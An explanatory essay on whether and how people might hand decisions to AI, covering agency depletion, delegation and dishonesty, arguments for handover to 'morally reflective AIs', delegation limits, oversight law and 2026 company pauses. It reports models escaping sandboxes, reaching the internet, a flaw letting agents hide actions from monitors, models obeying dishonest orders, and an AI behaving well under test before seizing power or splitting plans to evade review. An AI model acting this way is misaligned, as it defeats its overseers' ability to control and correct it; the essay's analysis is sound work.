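An AI adviser could also erode people's ability to decide what they want. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) defines a person's agency as the total value of the worthwhile goals open to her, counting how good each goal would be and how able she is to reach it. An AI that looks only for actions she would approve of has no reason to protect goals she isn't thinking about. It may even have a reason to simplify her wishes, because simple wishes are easier to satisfy.

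They illustrate this with a simulated person who chooses 10,000 times between four options that are equally rewarding on average. When only random events change how much she values each option, she keeps choosing all four. Then they add an AI that recommends whichever option it estimates she values most, and each recommendation makes her value that option slightly more. This nudge is only 1/200 as large as the random changes, but she eventually chooses one option almost exclusively.

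Such a small nudge can matter because it always pushes in the same direction. If random changes have a typical size of 1, 10,000 of them usually add up to only about √10,000 = 100, because they mostly cancel out. But 10,000 nudges of 0.005 add up to 50. The nudge also favours whichever option is already ahead, so it tends to extend a lead that began by chance.

The simulation makes this result likely by assuming that advice always makes the recommended option more appealing. Real people also get bored, and their friends suggest other things. But the simulated person collects more reward with the AI than without it, so someone who measured only her satisfaction would think the advice had succeeded. An AI that uses only her original values still narrows her choices, but by less. A fixed limit on how far the AI can shift her values works better.

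More generally, Mitelut and colleagues want an AI to choose the action *a* that maximises:

A(*a*) + Σ wᵢ × vᵢ

A(*a*) is how much the AI expects the person to approve of the action, vᵢ is the value of her goal *i* after the action, and wᵢ is a penalty factor if the action makes that goal less valuable and 1 otherwise. They also add up the effects on other people's goals. Since nobody could calculate all this, they suggest that in practice the AI should check its plans against basic human rights.

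The formula is flawed because its penalty factor multiplies what is left of a goal, so it has no effect when the goal disappears completely. Suppose the widow planning her retirement values travel at 5, gardening at 3 and teaching at 2, a total of 10. A plan that raises travel to 12 and makes the other two impossible scores 12 whatever the penalty factor is, so the second part of the formula favours it. Subtracting the size of each loss instead would give 12 − 3 − 2 = 7, giving the AI a reason to leave her other options open.

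*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes a more obvious loss of control. Krook compares humanity's future to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for someone it considers unable to manage their own affairs. In his scenario, AI acts in people's best interests and makes much better decisions than they do. People can then either decide for themselves and get worse results or submit to the AI. He thinks no reward could make up for losing the ability to direct one's own life.

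People can partly avoid this dilemma. Someone can follow an AI's medical advice and ignore its advice about holidays. It needn't be illogical for her to choose a holiday the AI considers worse, because making the decision herself may be part of what she values. The dilemma is harder to avoid when a decision affects others. A mother who rejects the AI's treatment for her child might have to defend herself in court, and a captain who overrules the AI's route might find that nobody will insure her ship. Krook expects institutions to start favouring the AI's decisions over people's. People could then lose the choice even if they still wanted it.

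An aligned AI could help by offering several options, explaining what each would rule out, and encouraging people to practise deciding, as good teachers do. But an AI that tries to do what the people it works for intend will help in this way only if they want it to, and a tired widow who says "just choose for me" does not. If the AI refuses to choose, to protect her future independence, it overrules what she wants now. This conflict is easiest to manage if she sets the terms beforehand, perhaps by telling the AI to make her choose her own holidays even when she would rather not.

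If millions of people consult copies of one AI all day, it could nudge what they want in the same direction. Parents, friends and advertisers have always shaped what people want too, but they pull in different directions, and a person can compare them.

### People avoid responsibility

Vague instructions let people benefit from wrongdoing without ordering it. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025. Participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could make money by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When a machine did the reporting and participants only told it how far to favour profit over accuracy, between 12% and 16% were honest. Participants cheated less when they had to give the machine explicit rules, where cheating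 meant spelling out the lie.

In related experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or another person to carry out. They didn't consistently ask for more cheating from the models than from people, but the models were far more likely than people to obey completely dishonest instructions. Telling the models not to cheat at that task made them obey less often, but usually didn't stop them altogether.

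Lying about a die roll for a little money is very different from running a company, but the same temptation exists when a manager tells an AI to "get our ships through customs faster". The AI may pay bribes she would never have asked for, and she can sincerely say that she didn't ask. Alignment could make this worse, because an AI that is good at working out what its principals intend may also work out what they would prefer not to say.

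Managers already give human subordinates vague goals that lead to wrongdoing, and courts have ways to hold those managers responsible. Those methods should carry over quite well if the law makes people answer for what their AI does. But they can't replace a subordinate who refuses or later testifies. An AI could partly fill that role by asking the manager to confirm in writing that she wants a bribe paid, which would make her instruction explicit.

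### Which harms need superintelligent AI?

Most of these harms don't require AI to be cleverer than people, only good enough for people to rely on it.

| Cause of harm | AI that could cause it | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has other goals | Agents of 2026 for limited damage, far more capable AI for lasting control | Alignment, and tests the AI can't influence |
| People can't check | AI good enough that people stop practising | Unaided practice and independent checks |
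| Nobody needs people | AI that does most jobs as well as people and more cheaply | Income and political power that don't depend on work |
| The AI changes what people want | A persistent recommendation system | A wide choice of options, and limits on influence |
| People avoid responsibility | Simple software that accepts a general goal | Explicit instructions and legal liability |

Superintelligence would still make most of these harms worse. People would understand less of the AI's plans and find its advice harder to turn down. It would also be much more plausible that a misaligned AI could defeat every attempt to correct it. But safety work that focused only on that possibility would miss harms that could arrive sooner.

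### What makes a handover irreversible

A company can take its planning back from AI only if it can stay in business while it trains new planners. A shipping company that would go bankrupt first would need a lender to keep it going or a rival with planners to spare. Neither would be available if every shipping line were in the same position.

Lost skills are therefore probably the easiest obstacle to overcome, as long as someone still has the knowledge or has left instructions people can follow. Lost leverage is harder to recover, because people would have to win it back from institutions that no longer need them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the worst governments of the past relied on people, and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. A government that ran on AI wouldn't depend on people in this way. If people's wishes have also changed, they may not try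 to recover either, and a misaligned AI may stop them if they do try.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the loss of influence could be permanent. These obstacles don't make a reversal physically impossible, but together they could make it impossible in practice. Part of the difficulty is that a handover is easiest to reverse early on, when there is little evidence of harm and the AI is saving everybody money. Later there may be much more harm but no easy way to measure it. Budzyń and colleagues could detect a decline because the Polish clinics had records from before the AI arrived and doctors who still worked without it on some days. A clinic whose doctors had never worked without AI would have nothing to compare them with.

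## Could handing over be the better choice?

People who keep control of their planning can also do great harm, so the dangers of a handover don't by themselves show that it would be a mistake. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, wrote the essay while visiting the research organisation Forethought. He agrees that some handovers would be terrible, such as one to AI that cares only about profit. But he thinks that in the best futures, people no longer make most of the important decisions.

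### Virtue, competence and speed

The first argument for handing over is that AI could be more virtuous than people. Evolution made people good at reproducing but only moderately honest and compassionate. Developers can train an AI directly towards honesty and compassion, and Bentham's Bulldog sees no clear limit to how far this training could go. He finds today's models friendlier and more reflective than people, and suspects he would prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to do the job.

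AI would also be more competent. A civilisation with superintelligent AI would have to share out the resources of space and stop small groups from destroying it with new technology, and people may not be clever enough to do either well. Finally, AI would be faster, and some threats may develop too quickly for any person to respond.

It is easy to believe that a superintelligent AI would be competent and fast, but those qualities help only if its aims are good, so the case for handing over depends mostly on its virtue. There is little evidence of that virtue. Kind answers in conversation don't show much, because a model gives up nothing by being kind there. A better test is how it acts when it has power and could get away with something worse. In 2026, agents built on models that discuss ethics quite sensibly also broke into other organisations' computers.

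Letting people veto an AI's plans can be useful even if they nearly always misuse the veto. He objects that this would be like letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who would nearly always be right when they disagreed. But suppose an AI proposes 1,000 plans, of which one would be a catastrophe that does 10,000 units of harm, while each of the others does 10 units of good. If people wrongly block a tenth of the good plans, they lose about 1,000 units of good. If they have an even chance of blocking the catastrophe, they prevent 5,000 units of harm on average. Only about one veto in 200 would be right, but people would still be better off with the veto. The chess example lacks this kind of risk, because Carlsen certainly wants to win and his worst move can only lose a game.

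### Letting the AI change its aims

An AI could have every virtue people admire today and still share their moral mistakes. Nearly every past society did things that people now find monstrous, and ours is probably no exception. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that we may be wrong to ignore the suffering of wild animals, which make up almost all the creatures that can feel. People might also mistreat *digital minds*, meaning AI systems that have experiences. Nobody knows whether these are possible, but if they are, they could vastly outnumber people.

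He therefore wants to hand over to AI that thinks carefully about ethics and changes its aims when it finds good reasons to. He finds the idea of making today's values permanent, which he calls *lock-in*, as frightening as if the ancient Egyptians had made theirs permanent. He thinks the AI should find and follow the correct morality if there is one. Otherwise, it should act like a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to the number of people who would hold it after careful reflection.

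He guesses that a future based on such a compromise would be worth less than a tenth of one based on the correct morality. If people stay in charge, he expects that nobody will steer the future by any moral view. He guesses that such a future would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise, because most people wouldn't use their resources specifically to produce value. Even a careful compromise could fall far short of the correct morality, because moral theories can disagree completely about what to do with vast resources. Suppose one world contains 1,000 people with barely worthwhile lives, each with a welfare of 1, and another contains ten people, each with a welfare of 50. Under *totalism*, which adds up everyone's welfare, the first world is better, by 1,000 to 500. On a *critical-level* view, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some level. If that level is 10, the second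 world is better, because it is worth 10 × (50 − 10) = 400 and the first is worth 1,000 × (1 − 10) = −9,000.

An AI that filled a galaxy with the first kind of world would have done something wonderful or something dreadful, depending on which theory is right. The example supports his claim that moral mistakes could be enormously bad, but it also shows why an AI that acts on one theory is more dangerous. People who follow no theory consistently will probably produce neither the best outcome nor the worst.

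In case people hated the AI's conclusions, he suggests a bargain in which people keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, and the AI uses the rest of the universe for what it considers best. He also points out that values will change greatly over thousands of years anyway, and that unless somebody guides the change, the values that spread most easily will survive. Finally, he compares the AI's moral discoveries to learning that a drink contains poison. If you would refuse the drink once you knew more, you have a reason to refuse it now.

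The comparison with poison is only partly convincing. Someone who learns about the poison still wants to stay alive, as she did before. But moral reflection could change what she wants, and she may see no reason to adopt the wishes of a wiser person whom she wouldn't recognise as herself. The bargain is more attractive, but people would need some way to enforce it against an AI that controlled everything outside the solar system.

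### Are people safe to leave in charge?

Wei Dai also thinks it can be dangerous to leave people in charge. They can give in to corruption or manipulation. They can also make terrible choices in unfamiliar situations, and an AI that faithfully obeys them will help them do so. When Shah asked where else an AI's goal could come from, Dai's answers included idealised people and a general method for doing philosophy.

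The AI that Bentham's Bulldog wants would use something like this philosophical method. People wouldn't have to write down the right goal, because the AI would work it out. But they would still choose which AI to trust with the job, and Shah's question applies to that choice too. A government whose bad values would lead it to write a terrible goal may also prefer an AI philosopher that flatters it.

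An AI could also reason well and still reach a conclusion that is bad for people. It might decide, for example, that it should look after its own interests and cooperate only with those strong enough to offer something in return. Once people had handed over their power, they would have little to offer. We know that some people have improved their moral views by thinking about them, since many came to oppose slavery while others around them still profited from it, but we have no comparable record for an AI that holds power.

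### Six conditions

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most decisions only to AI that meets six conditions. He proposes checks for alignment and philosophical aptitude and describes how testing should proceed. He names no method for checking the other three conditions, so the checks given here are just the most obvious candidates.

| Condition | How someone might check | If handover comes first |
|---|---|---|
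| Alignment: the AI isn't secretly scheming | See whether it behaves well when it could misbehave, and inspect its internal workings | It uses its new power for its own ends |
| Philosophical aptitude | Ask philosophers to grade its reasoning | It confidently acts on a mistaken morality |
| No lock-in: it stays willing to change its values | See whether it changes its mind when it hears good new arguments | Its present mistakes become permanent |
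| Coherence: its preferences change only for good reasons | Ask it the same question in many forms | Whoever words the question influences the decision |
| Intelligence | Compare its decisions with those of the best people | It makes mistakes that people would have avoided |
| Testing | Let it run a company, then advise on high-stakes decisions | The first serious failure happens when it is already in charge |

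Good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment if the AI can tell when someone is testing it. He argues that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide sooner. An AI that meant to seize power might also behave perfectly until it could succeed.

Philosophical aptitude may be even harder to check, because philosophy has no set of known correct answers to check against. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could ever build an AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they can't, he expects AI to get closer to those answers than people do.

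In one of his plans, human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, and developers use the grades to train AIs that are slightly better at philosophy than the graders. Those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, just as a reader can admire a proof she couldn't have found. According to Forethought, Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed the philosopher on its podcast, doubted that this would work well enough. Small errors could accumulate. If each generation has a 95% chance of judging the next one correctly, the chance that ten in a row do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

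The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed another plan. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, with some trusting intuition more and others preferring simpler theories. They would find out which AIs do best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask those AIs about ethics. But an AI can forecast well and still have bad aims, which no forecasting test would reveal. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that ethics may depend on having the right intuitions to begin with, in which case the plan could fail.

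The conditions on coherence and lock-in are also difficult to check together. An AI should keep its values when someone merely rewords a question, but change them when someone offers a good argument. Examiners can check this only if they know which arguments are good, and on the hardest questions they wanted the AI to tell them that.

Running a company well would be good evidence of an AI's competence, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with permanent power. A company's owners can replace its chief executive, so an AI in that job has a reason to please them whatever its real aims are. It would lose that reason once it was in charge of everything and nobody could replace it.

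Competition could bring handover before anyone has finished these checks. It would also tend to favour some of the conditions over others, because companies want intelligent AI and will test whether it makes money, but have little commercial reason to prefer AI that is good at moral philosophy or willing to give up power. An early handover would therefore probably be to the profit-seeking AI that Bentham's Bulldog fears. He hopes that even a gradual handover will include some deliberate decisions, such as whether to give AI control of the legal system, when people can insist on the conditions. But by then they may depend on AI too much to refuse, so he also wants companies and governments to make sure in advance that the AI they build is virtuous and interested in moral reflection.

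*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a 2026 post, adds that a handover could relieve the pressure that caused it. An AI that shared people's values would recognise the danger of rapid progress and might be better than people at negotiating a slowdown with rivals. An early handover to such an AI might therefore give everyone more time, though the post also says that progress could instead become much faster.

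### Do people cooperate better through machines?

Some experiments suggest that groups can do better when machines act for their members. In a *collective-risk game*, a group has to reach a target together or face a possible loss. Suppose six people have $40 each. Unless they put a total of $120 into a shared fund, each has a 90% chance of losing whatever he has left. If everyone pays $20, everyone keeps $20. If nobody pays, each person keeps only $4 on average. But any one of them would do best if the other five paid $24 each and he paid nothing.

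*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people played games like this through artificial agents. Groups succeeded significantly more often when their members programmed an agent or picked a ready-made one than when they played for themselves. The likely reason is that agents commit players to a plan, so once the agents are playing, nobody can stop contributing out of anger at someone else's stinginess. Even players who could revise their agent's program kept trying to reach the target, and they seemed less discouraged by a bad first round than people who played without agents.

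But some players ended up with much more money than others, and afterwards most said they would rather have played the game themselves. Han and colleagues also describe studies in which people cooperated less with artificial agents than with other people, and exploited agents they expected to be generous. The die-roll experiments showed that acting through a machine can also make people less honest.

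These agents were simple, and the rules of the game had already set the target. Groups did better because people bound themselves in advance, so the results aren't evidence about whether an AI would choose better aims. For instance, the experiments give two fishing fleets that distrust each other a reason to try using AI to enforce a catch limit, but no reason to let it decide how many fish the sea should contain.

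### Who is entitled to decide?

Even if an AI would govern better than people, it might have no right to. Bentham's Bulldog answers that voters already hand most decisions to representatives. But voters can remove their representatives at the next election, whereas a handover would bind everyone born afterwards as well as those who voted against it. He doubts that this matters much, since nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should vote on how to treat it. He also finds it plausible that democracy is valuable only because it leads to good decisions.

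He also argues that refusing to hand over could leave far more beings without a say. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as people. If AI were more likely than people to consider these minds' interests, then on average billions of beings would benefit for each person who lost a vote. With numbers this large, however, a tiny chance of helping or harming is enough to make almost any policy look justified or terrible. An AI with mistaken views about digital minds could also hurt as many of them as a wise one could help.

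Many people also care about governing themselves, apart from how well they do it. People in a colony may want independence even if they expect the foreign officials to run the railways better. Someone can accept expert advice on nearly everything and still want their country to make its own mistakes. One reply is that people have no right to make mistakes at the expense of billions of others. That reply is strong for decisions about how to treat digital minds, but weak for decisions about how a town should use its own park.

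People may also disagree about what makes one decision better than another. Suppose a dam would give a million people electricity but flood a valley where 500 people live. Engineers can check an AI's forecasts of how much power the dam would produce and how far the water would rise. But the valley's residents could accept every forecast and still disagree with the AI's decision to build it.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that ordinary democracy and markets deal with such disagreements better than radical new institutions would. These systems can correct mistakes without anybody knowing in advance which values are right. For example, Karl Marx identified real problems in the industrial economies of his time and predicted a crisis, but democratic governments responded in ways he didn't foresee, such as building welfare states. Markets also draw out knowledge that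 a planner can't simply collect, because people often can't explain what they want and may not know until they see what is on offer and at what price. Even a superintelligent AI that analysed all the world's data could still lack this knowledge.

This is a good argument against letting one AI plan a whole economy, but history may be a less reliable guide if AI does most of the work. Democracy developed when governments needed ordinary people, and gradual disempowerment would remove that need. Goldstein and Salib themselves think liberal institutions may need radical changes to include AI.

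One problem they mention is that AI voters would be easy to copy. If 51 million people vote for one candidate and 49 million for another, anyone who can run slightly more than two million copies of a loyal AI can reverse the result. This is a problem for Bentham's Bulldog, who sees votes for digital minds as one of the most promising routes to handover, and a fully liberal one.

Whoever shapes the AI could gain the power that people hand over. A company might train an AI that reasons impressively about ethics but quietly favours the company's owners. Bentham's Bulldog suggests having an international project build the AI, or requiring models from several leading companies to agree before they can act. Requiring agreement would make it harder for one company to cheat, but it would work less well if the models had learned the same biases from the same data, or if one government could pressure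 all the companies.

AI could also help people govern themselves. Han and colleagues describe a theoretical model of towns whose residents vote repeatedly on how to spend public money. When an AI learned absent voters' preferences and voted on their behalf, the results were similar to those with full turnout, and minorities got what they wanted more regularly. An AI like this takes its aims from the voters, so a town could use it without letting AI decide what is good for people.

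### Letting AI compete while people think

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed another division of labour. He distinguishes *deliberation*, in which people work out what they want and settle their disagreements, from *competition*, in which they try to get ahead of each other. At present competition interferes with deliberation, because people who stop to think lose ground to those who don't. If two rival countries had aligned AI, each could let its AI earn money and provide defence while its citizens took their time deciding what they wanted. The citizens could later tell the AI how to use what it had gained.

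This plan hands a lot of planning to AI but leaves the aims to people. It requires AI that is aligned and strong enough to protect them, and it doesn't stop people from manipulating each other while they deliberate. A country might also become less willing to compromise once it sees that its AI is winning. Christiano acknowledges these difficulties, and also that competition has been a useful check on foolish ideas, since groups that believe absurd things tend to lose influence.

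Dai doubts that most people can deliberate well without this check. In his view, good habits of reasoning spread from the European Enlightenment largely because societies that adopted them became richer or won wars. Without such pressure, he thinks, those habits might drift as clothing fashions do. People also think and argue partly to gain status and allies, and it's unclear what would motivate them once AI did their competing. Dai expects bad deliberation to destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed about 20%, with half of that loss coming from mistakes that the wisest people alive could already avoid. Neither had much evidence, because the situation has never existed.

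If Dai is right, giving people time to think isn't enough, and the case for letting AI do some of the moral thinking becomes stronger. But a group of AI philosophers with no rivals could drift too, and people might find that harder to notice.

### Now, later or never

Bentham's Bulldog and Christiano both favour handing over later. Christiano expects people to give up responsibility someday, but not to the first AI that could take it. Suppose a good AI in charge would be worth 100, a bad one 0, and people staying in charge 10, in line with the low value that Bentham's Bulldog gives to human control. If today's AI has a 50% chance of being good, handing over now is worth 50, which is much better than never doing so. But if waiting would raise that chance to 90%, handing over later is worth 90, provided people still can. If there is a chance *x* that they lose the opportunity and stay in charge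 for good, waiting is worth:

90(1 − *x*) + 10*x* = 90 − 80*x*

This is more than 50 as long as *x* is below 50%. So even someone with a very low opinion of human government should usually wait if waiting makes the AI much safer. The case for acting now is strongest if a worse AI is about to take over anyway.

The case for "never" depends on how much people's control is worth. Someone who values it at 95 shouldn't hand over even to an AI with a 90% chance of being good. Krook comes close to this view when he says no reward could make up for losing the ability to direct one's own life.

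A policy of never handing over may also be hard to maintain. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people could stay in charge indefinitely only with very strong central coordination, because somebody would always be tempted to hand over to gain AI's advantages. If a worldwide ban had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 63% chance of failing within a century. Supporters of a ban therefore have a reason to care what kind of AI would take over if the ban failed, and to work on the six conditions even though they hope nobody will need them.

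## Can people hand over part and keep the rest?

People could let AI plan and carry out most work while they still choose the aims, decide whether to take irreversible steps, and keep the practical ability to take the planning back. Some Americans surveyed about AI in 2026 wanted a similar arrangement, in which they would approve major changes. Such a division would last only if it survived competition and people continued to use the powers they kept.

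### Limits on what an AI may do

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, works out in some detail how to limit an AI's authority. It argues that whoever delegates a job has to pass on authority and settle who will answer for the result, as well as split the job into pieces. An AI's freedom should depend on, among other things, whether anyone can undo its actions and how easily someone can check its work. For example, an AI could have more freedom to draft emails than to send them, because a sent email can't be taken back. A computer can check a formal proof, whereas open-ended research needs either an AI that people already trust or expensive oversight.

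Under their proposal, an agent doing routine work would have standing permissions. For high-stakes work, it would have access only during the task, and sometimes only after a person approved. An agent that hired another could pass on only the permissions needed for that work, so an agent hired to book the shipping company's berths couldn't also buy its fuel. If an agent behaved suspiciously, software would cancel its permissions all along the chain without waiting for a person. Knight Capital had no such cut-off in 2012. Spending limits also have to cover totals, since an agent that may spend $100,000 at a time can commit $10 million in 100 purchases.

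Tomašev and colleagues would hand over a task only if there is a precise way to check the result. They would divide any other task into smaller ones until each can be checked this way. This works well for software, but less well for strategy. The company could split the question of whether to leave the grain trade into forecasts of freight rates, fuel prices and port fees, and have someone check each forecast. All of them could be sound and the decision still bad if the AI weighed them poorly, and nobody would have checked that.

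Responsibility gets harder to trace as chains of agents get longer. Suppose the company's AI hires a broker's agent, which hires a surveyor's agent to inspect a ship. Nobody at the company can realistically audit the surveyor. Tomašev and colleagues propose *liability firebreaks*, points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. In practice, an owner or insurer would have to cover that liability, because the agent has no money of its own unless someone provides it.

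This design has not been tested. It also assumes that agents stay within their limits, which requires either better security than AI companies had in 2026 or a reliably corrigible AI.

### Which decisions the shipping company could keep

Here is how the company might sort its decisions:

| Decision | Can the company undo it? | Who can check it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route of one voyage | Yes, for the price of a detour | Another forecaster, and the result appears within weeks | AI |
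| A month's fuel | Mostly, by reselling it at a small loss | Anyone who can see market prices | AI, up to a monthly total |
| A new ship for $80 million | Only by losing a large deposit | Engineers can check the design, but demand takes years to appear | The board |
| Dismissing the last route planners | Hardly, once they have found other work | Nobody, until the company needs them | The board |
| Dropping the island port | Partly, though some islanders may have moved away | Accountants can check what the port costs, but not whether it is worth it | The board |

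Competition puts little pressure on people to hand over decisions that are rare, large and slow. The board has the time and money to think about the new ship. An independent study costing $200,000 would add 0.25% to the ship's price, and a month's delay matters little if the shipyard needs two years to build the ship, so a rival that skipped the study would gain almost nothing.

Keeping the power to take back route planning is more expensive, because the company has to pay for it every year. Tomašev and colleagues suggest deliberately giving people some tasks that the AI would otherwise do, so that they keep their skills. Suppose the company employs three planners for a total of $300,000 a year and has them plan 100 voyages, each of which earns $3,000 less than it would with the AI's route, for a total cost of $600,000 a year. If the company had to stop using the AI, it would lose $20 million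 without the planners but only $5 million with them. If there is a 5% chance of this each year, the planners save an average of 0.05 × $15 million = $750,000 a year, so they are worth keeping.

If the chance is below 4%, the company would make more money by dismissing them. Nobody knows the true figure, and each year without trouble makes a low estimate easier to believe. This is probably where the division is weakest. A board might keep its authority over new ships for decades, yet a round of budget cuts could end its ability to take back route planning.

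### Approving without thinking

Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *zone of indifference* from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. Today's AI systems have a wide one, since they usually comply unless a request breaks a definite rule. A small misunderstanding can therefore pass through a long chain of agents unchallenged. Suppose the directors ask for lower port costs. The planning agent tells a scheduling agent to cut the most expensive port calls, the scheduling agent cancels the weekly stop at the island, and a booking agent gives up the berth. Each instruction looks reasonable to the agent that receives it, but the island loses its service without the directors having discussed it.

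People who oversee AI also develop a zone of indifference, accepting its suggestions without scrutiny. To counter this, Tomašev and colleagues propose some deliberate friction, such as having an agent question ambiguous requests and sometimes requiring the manager to give her reasons on the approval screen. But people stop paying attention when they get too many requests. A manager with six hours a day for approvals can spend one minute on each of 360 plans or half an hour on each of 12. She will probably do more good reviewing the 12, provided they are the right ones.

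If the AI picks the 12 plans she reviews, it also decides what she won't see. The board could instead require in advance that she see every plan that exceeds a certain cost, involves a new contractor or can't be undone, along with a few chosen at random. The random ones matter because an AI could keep a plan below the limits by splitting it into parts.

A person who approves plans without real control can end up taking the blame for them. Tomašev and colleagues call this position a *moral crumple zone*, a term from Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and here the employee absorbs the liability. If a ship runs aground on one of the 360 routes the manager approved that day, the company can point to her signature, even though no one could have found the fault in a minute. A rule that merely requires a human signature could therefore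 make things worse by giving companies someone to blame without making any voyage safer.

### Rules that could protect the division

Tomašev and colleagues expect agents in a competitive market to skip expensive checks, so they want governments to set *safety floors*, which are mandatory checks for certain kinds of task. A floor could also protect the shipping company's planners, for example by requiring every shipping line to show once a year that it could run its ships for a week without AI.

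Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a floor of this general kind by requiring developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as lifts. It would cover an AI that chose which planners to dismiss, but probably not one that only chose routes. Even where the requirement applies, people who are able to overrule the system may never do so.

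Governments have made similar statements about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control the decision itself. The first statement is considerably stronger because it also covers the information behind the decision. If a president has ten minutes to respond to an AI's warning of an attack, she still makes the decision, but nearly everything she knows comes from the AI. Neither statement came with inspections, but each country has its own reason to comply, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war.

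Liability could also support the division by making companies pay for the harm they do to others, but only if the company bears the cost, not just the employee who signed. American law on this is unsettled. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a federal task force is considering whether and how existing liability laws could hold AI companies accountable. President Trump announced the task force on 4 October, and it is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

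Regulators can't enforce a division that they can't see. Pistillo and colleagues want the American government to set a standard for what AI companies disclose about the checks and decisions they hand to AI. They designed their measures for companies that build AI, but a shipping line could report much the same things:

| What a company would report | What this would mean for the shipping company |
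|---|---|
| Share of planted faults that get past both software and people | How many of 100 fake invoices it pays |
| Time from an agent's action to a person's repair | Hours between an unauthorised charter and its cancellation |
| How independently AI does each kind of task, and whether it leads every task in some line of work | Whether AI chooses, prices and books every voyage to one region |
| Resources that agents can use without asking | How much they can spend |
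| Decisions reserved for people | Ordering ships and dismissing planners |
| Share of planted bad proposals that people reject | How often the board turns down a ship with a hidden design fault |
| Reserved decisions that an AI made anyway | Any ship that an agent ordered by itself |

Regulators already use planted faults in other fields. American airport security adds images of fake weapons to screeners' X-ray displays, and medical laboratories have to analyse samples whose correct results only the examiner knows. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how well people perform, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

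They also doubt that voluntary disclosure will be enough. METR's inspection of Anthropic in autumn 2026 was the most extensive independent assessment so far. But the published version left out most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report how independently AI does their research. Two bills introduced in Congress in July 2026 would go further and give federal officials emergency powers over dangerous AI.

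### Have companies slowed down?

Several AI companies slowed down in 2026, but only briefly. OpenAI paused some of its training in August after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

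| Event | Trigger | Length | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | A model escaped its sandbox | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model reached the internet | 11 days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | A decision to improve security and alignment | About six weeks | Anthropic |
| White House accord | Incidents, and warnings from AI companies' own leaders | No slowdown required | Nobody |

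These pauses were short compared with the leads involved. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, an 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of its lead. The pauses are good evidence that a company can stop for a while without waiting for its competitors to stop too, but weak evidence that it could accept a permanent disadvantage.

Both of OpenAI's pauses also followed a definite event that someone noticed. No such event occurs when people gradually stop reading the AI's plans, or when a company's last planner retires. A company that reliably stops after an escape could still lose its ability to take planning back without anything prompting it to pause.

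OpenAI decided for itself when to restart training. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The company says it repaired these before resuming on 1 October. So people stopped the training, but relied on AI to help judge whether restarting was safe. Three weeks later, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a review they had carried out earlier in the year, which found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

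Employees of leading AI companies have also asked for a slower pace. Pistillo and colleagues cite *Pacing the Frontier*, an open statement from July 2026 that 1,386 of them signed. The signers can't order a pause, but they have influence because the companies still need them. That influence will shrink as AI takes over their research.

The most formal agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord imposes no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it, and names no auditors. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories' acknowledgment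 that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

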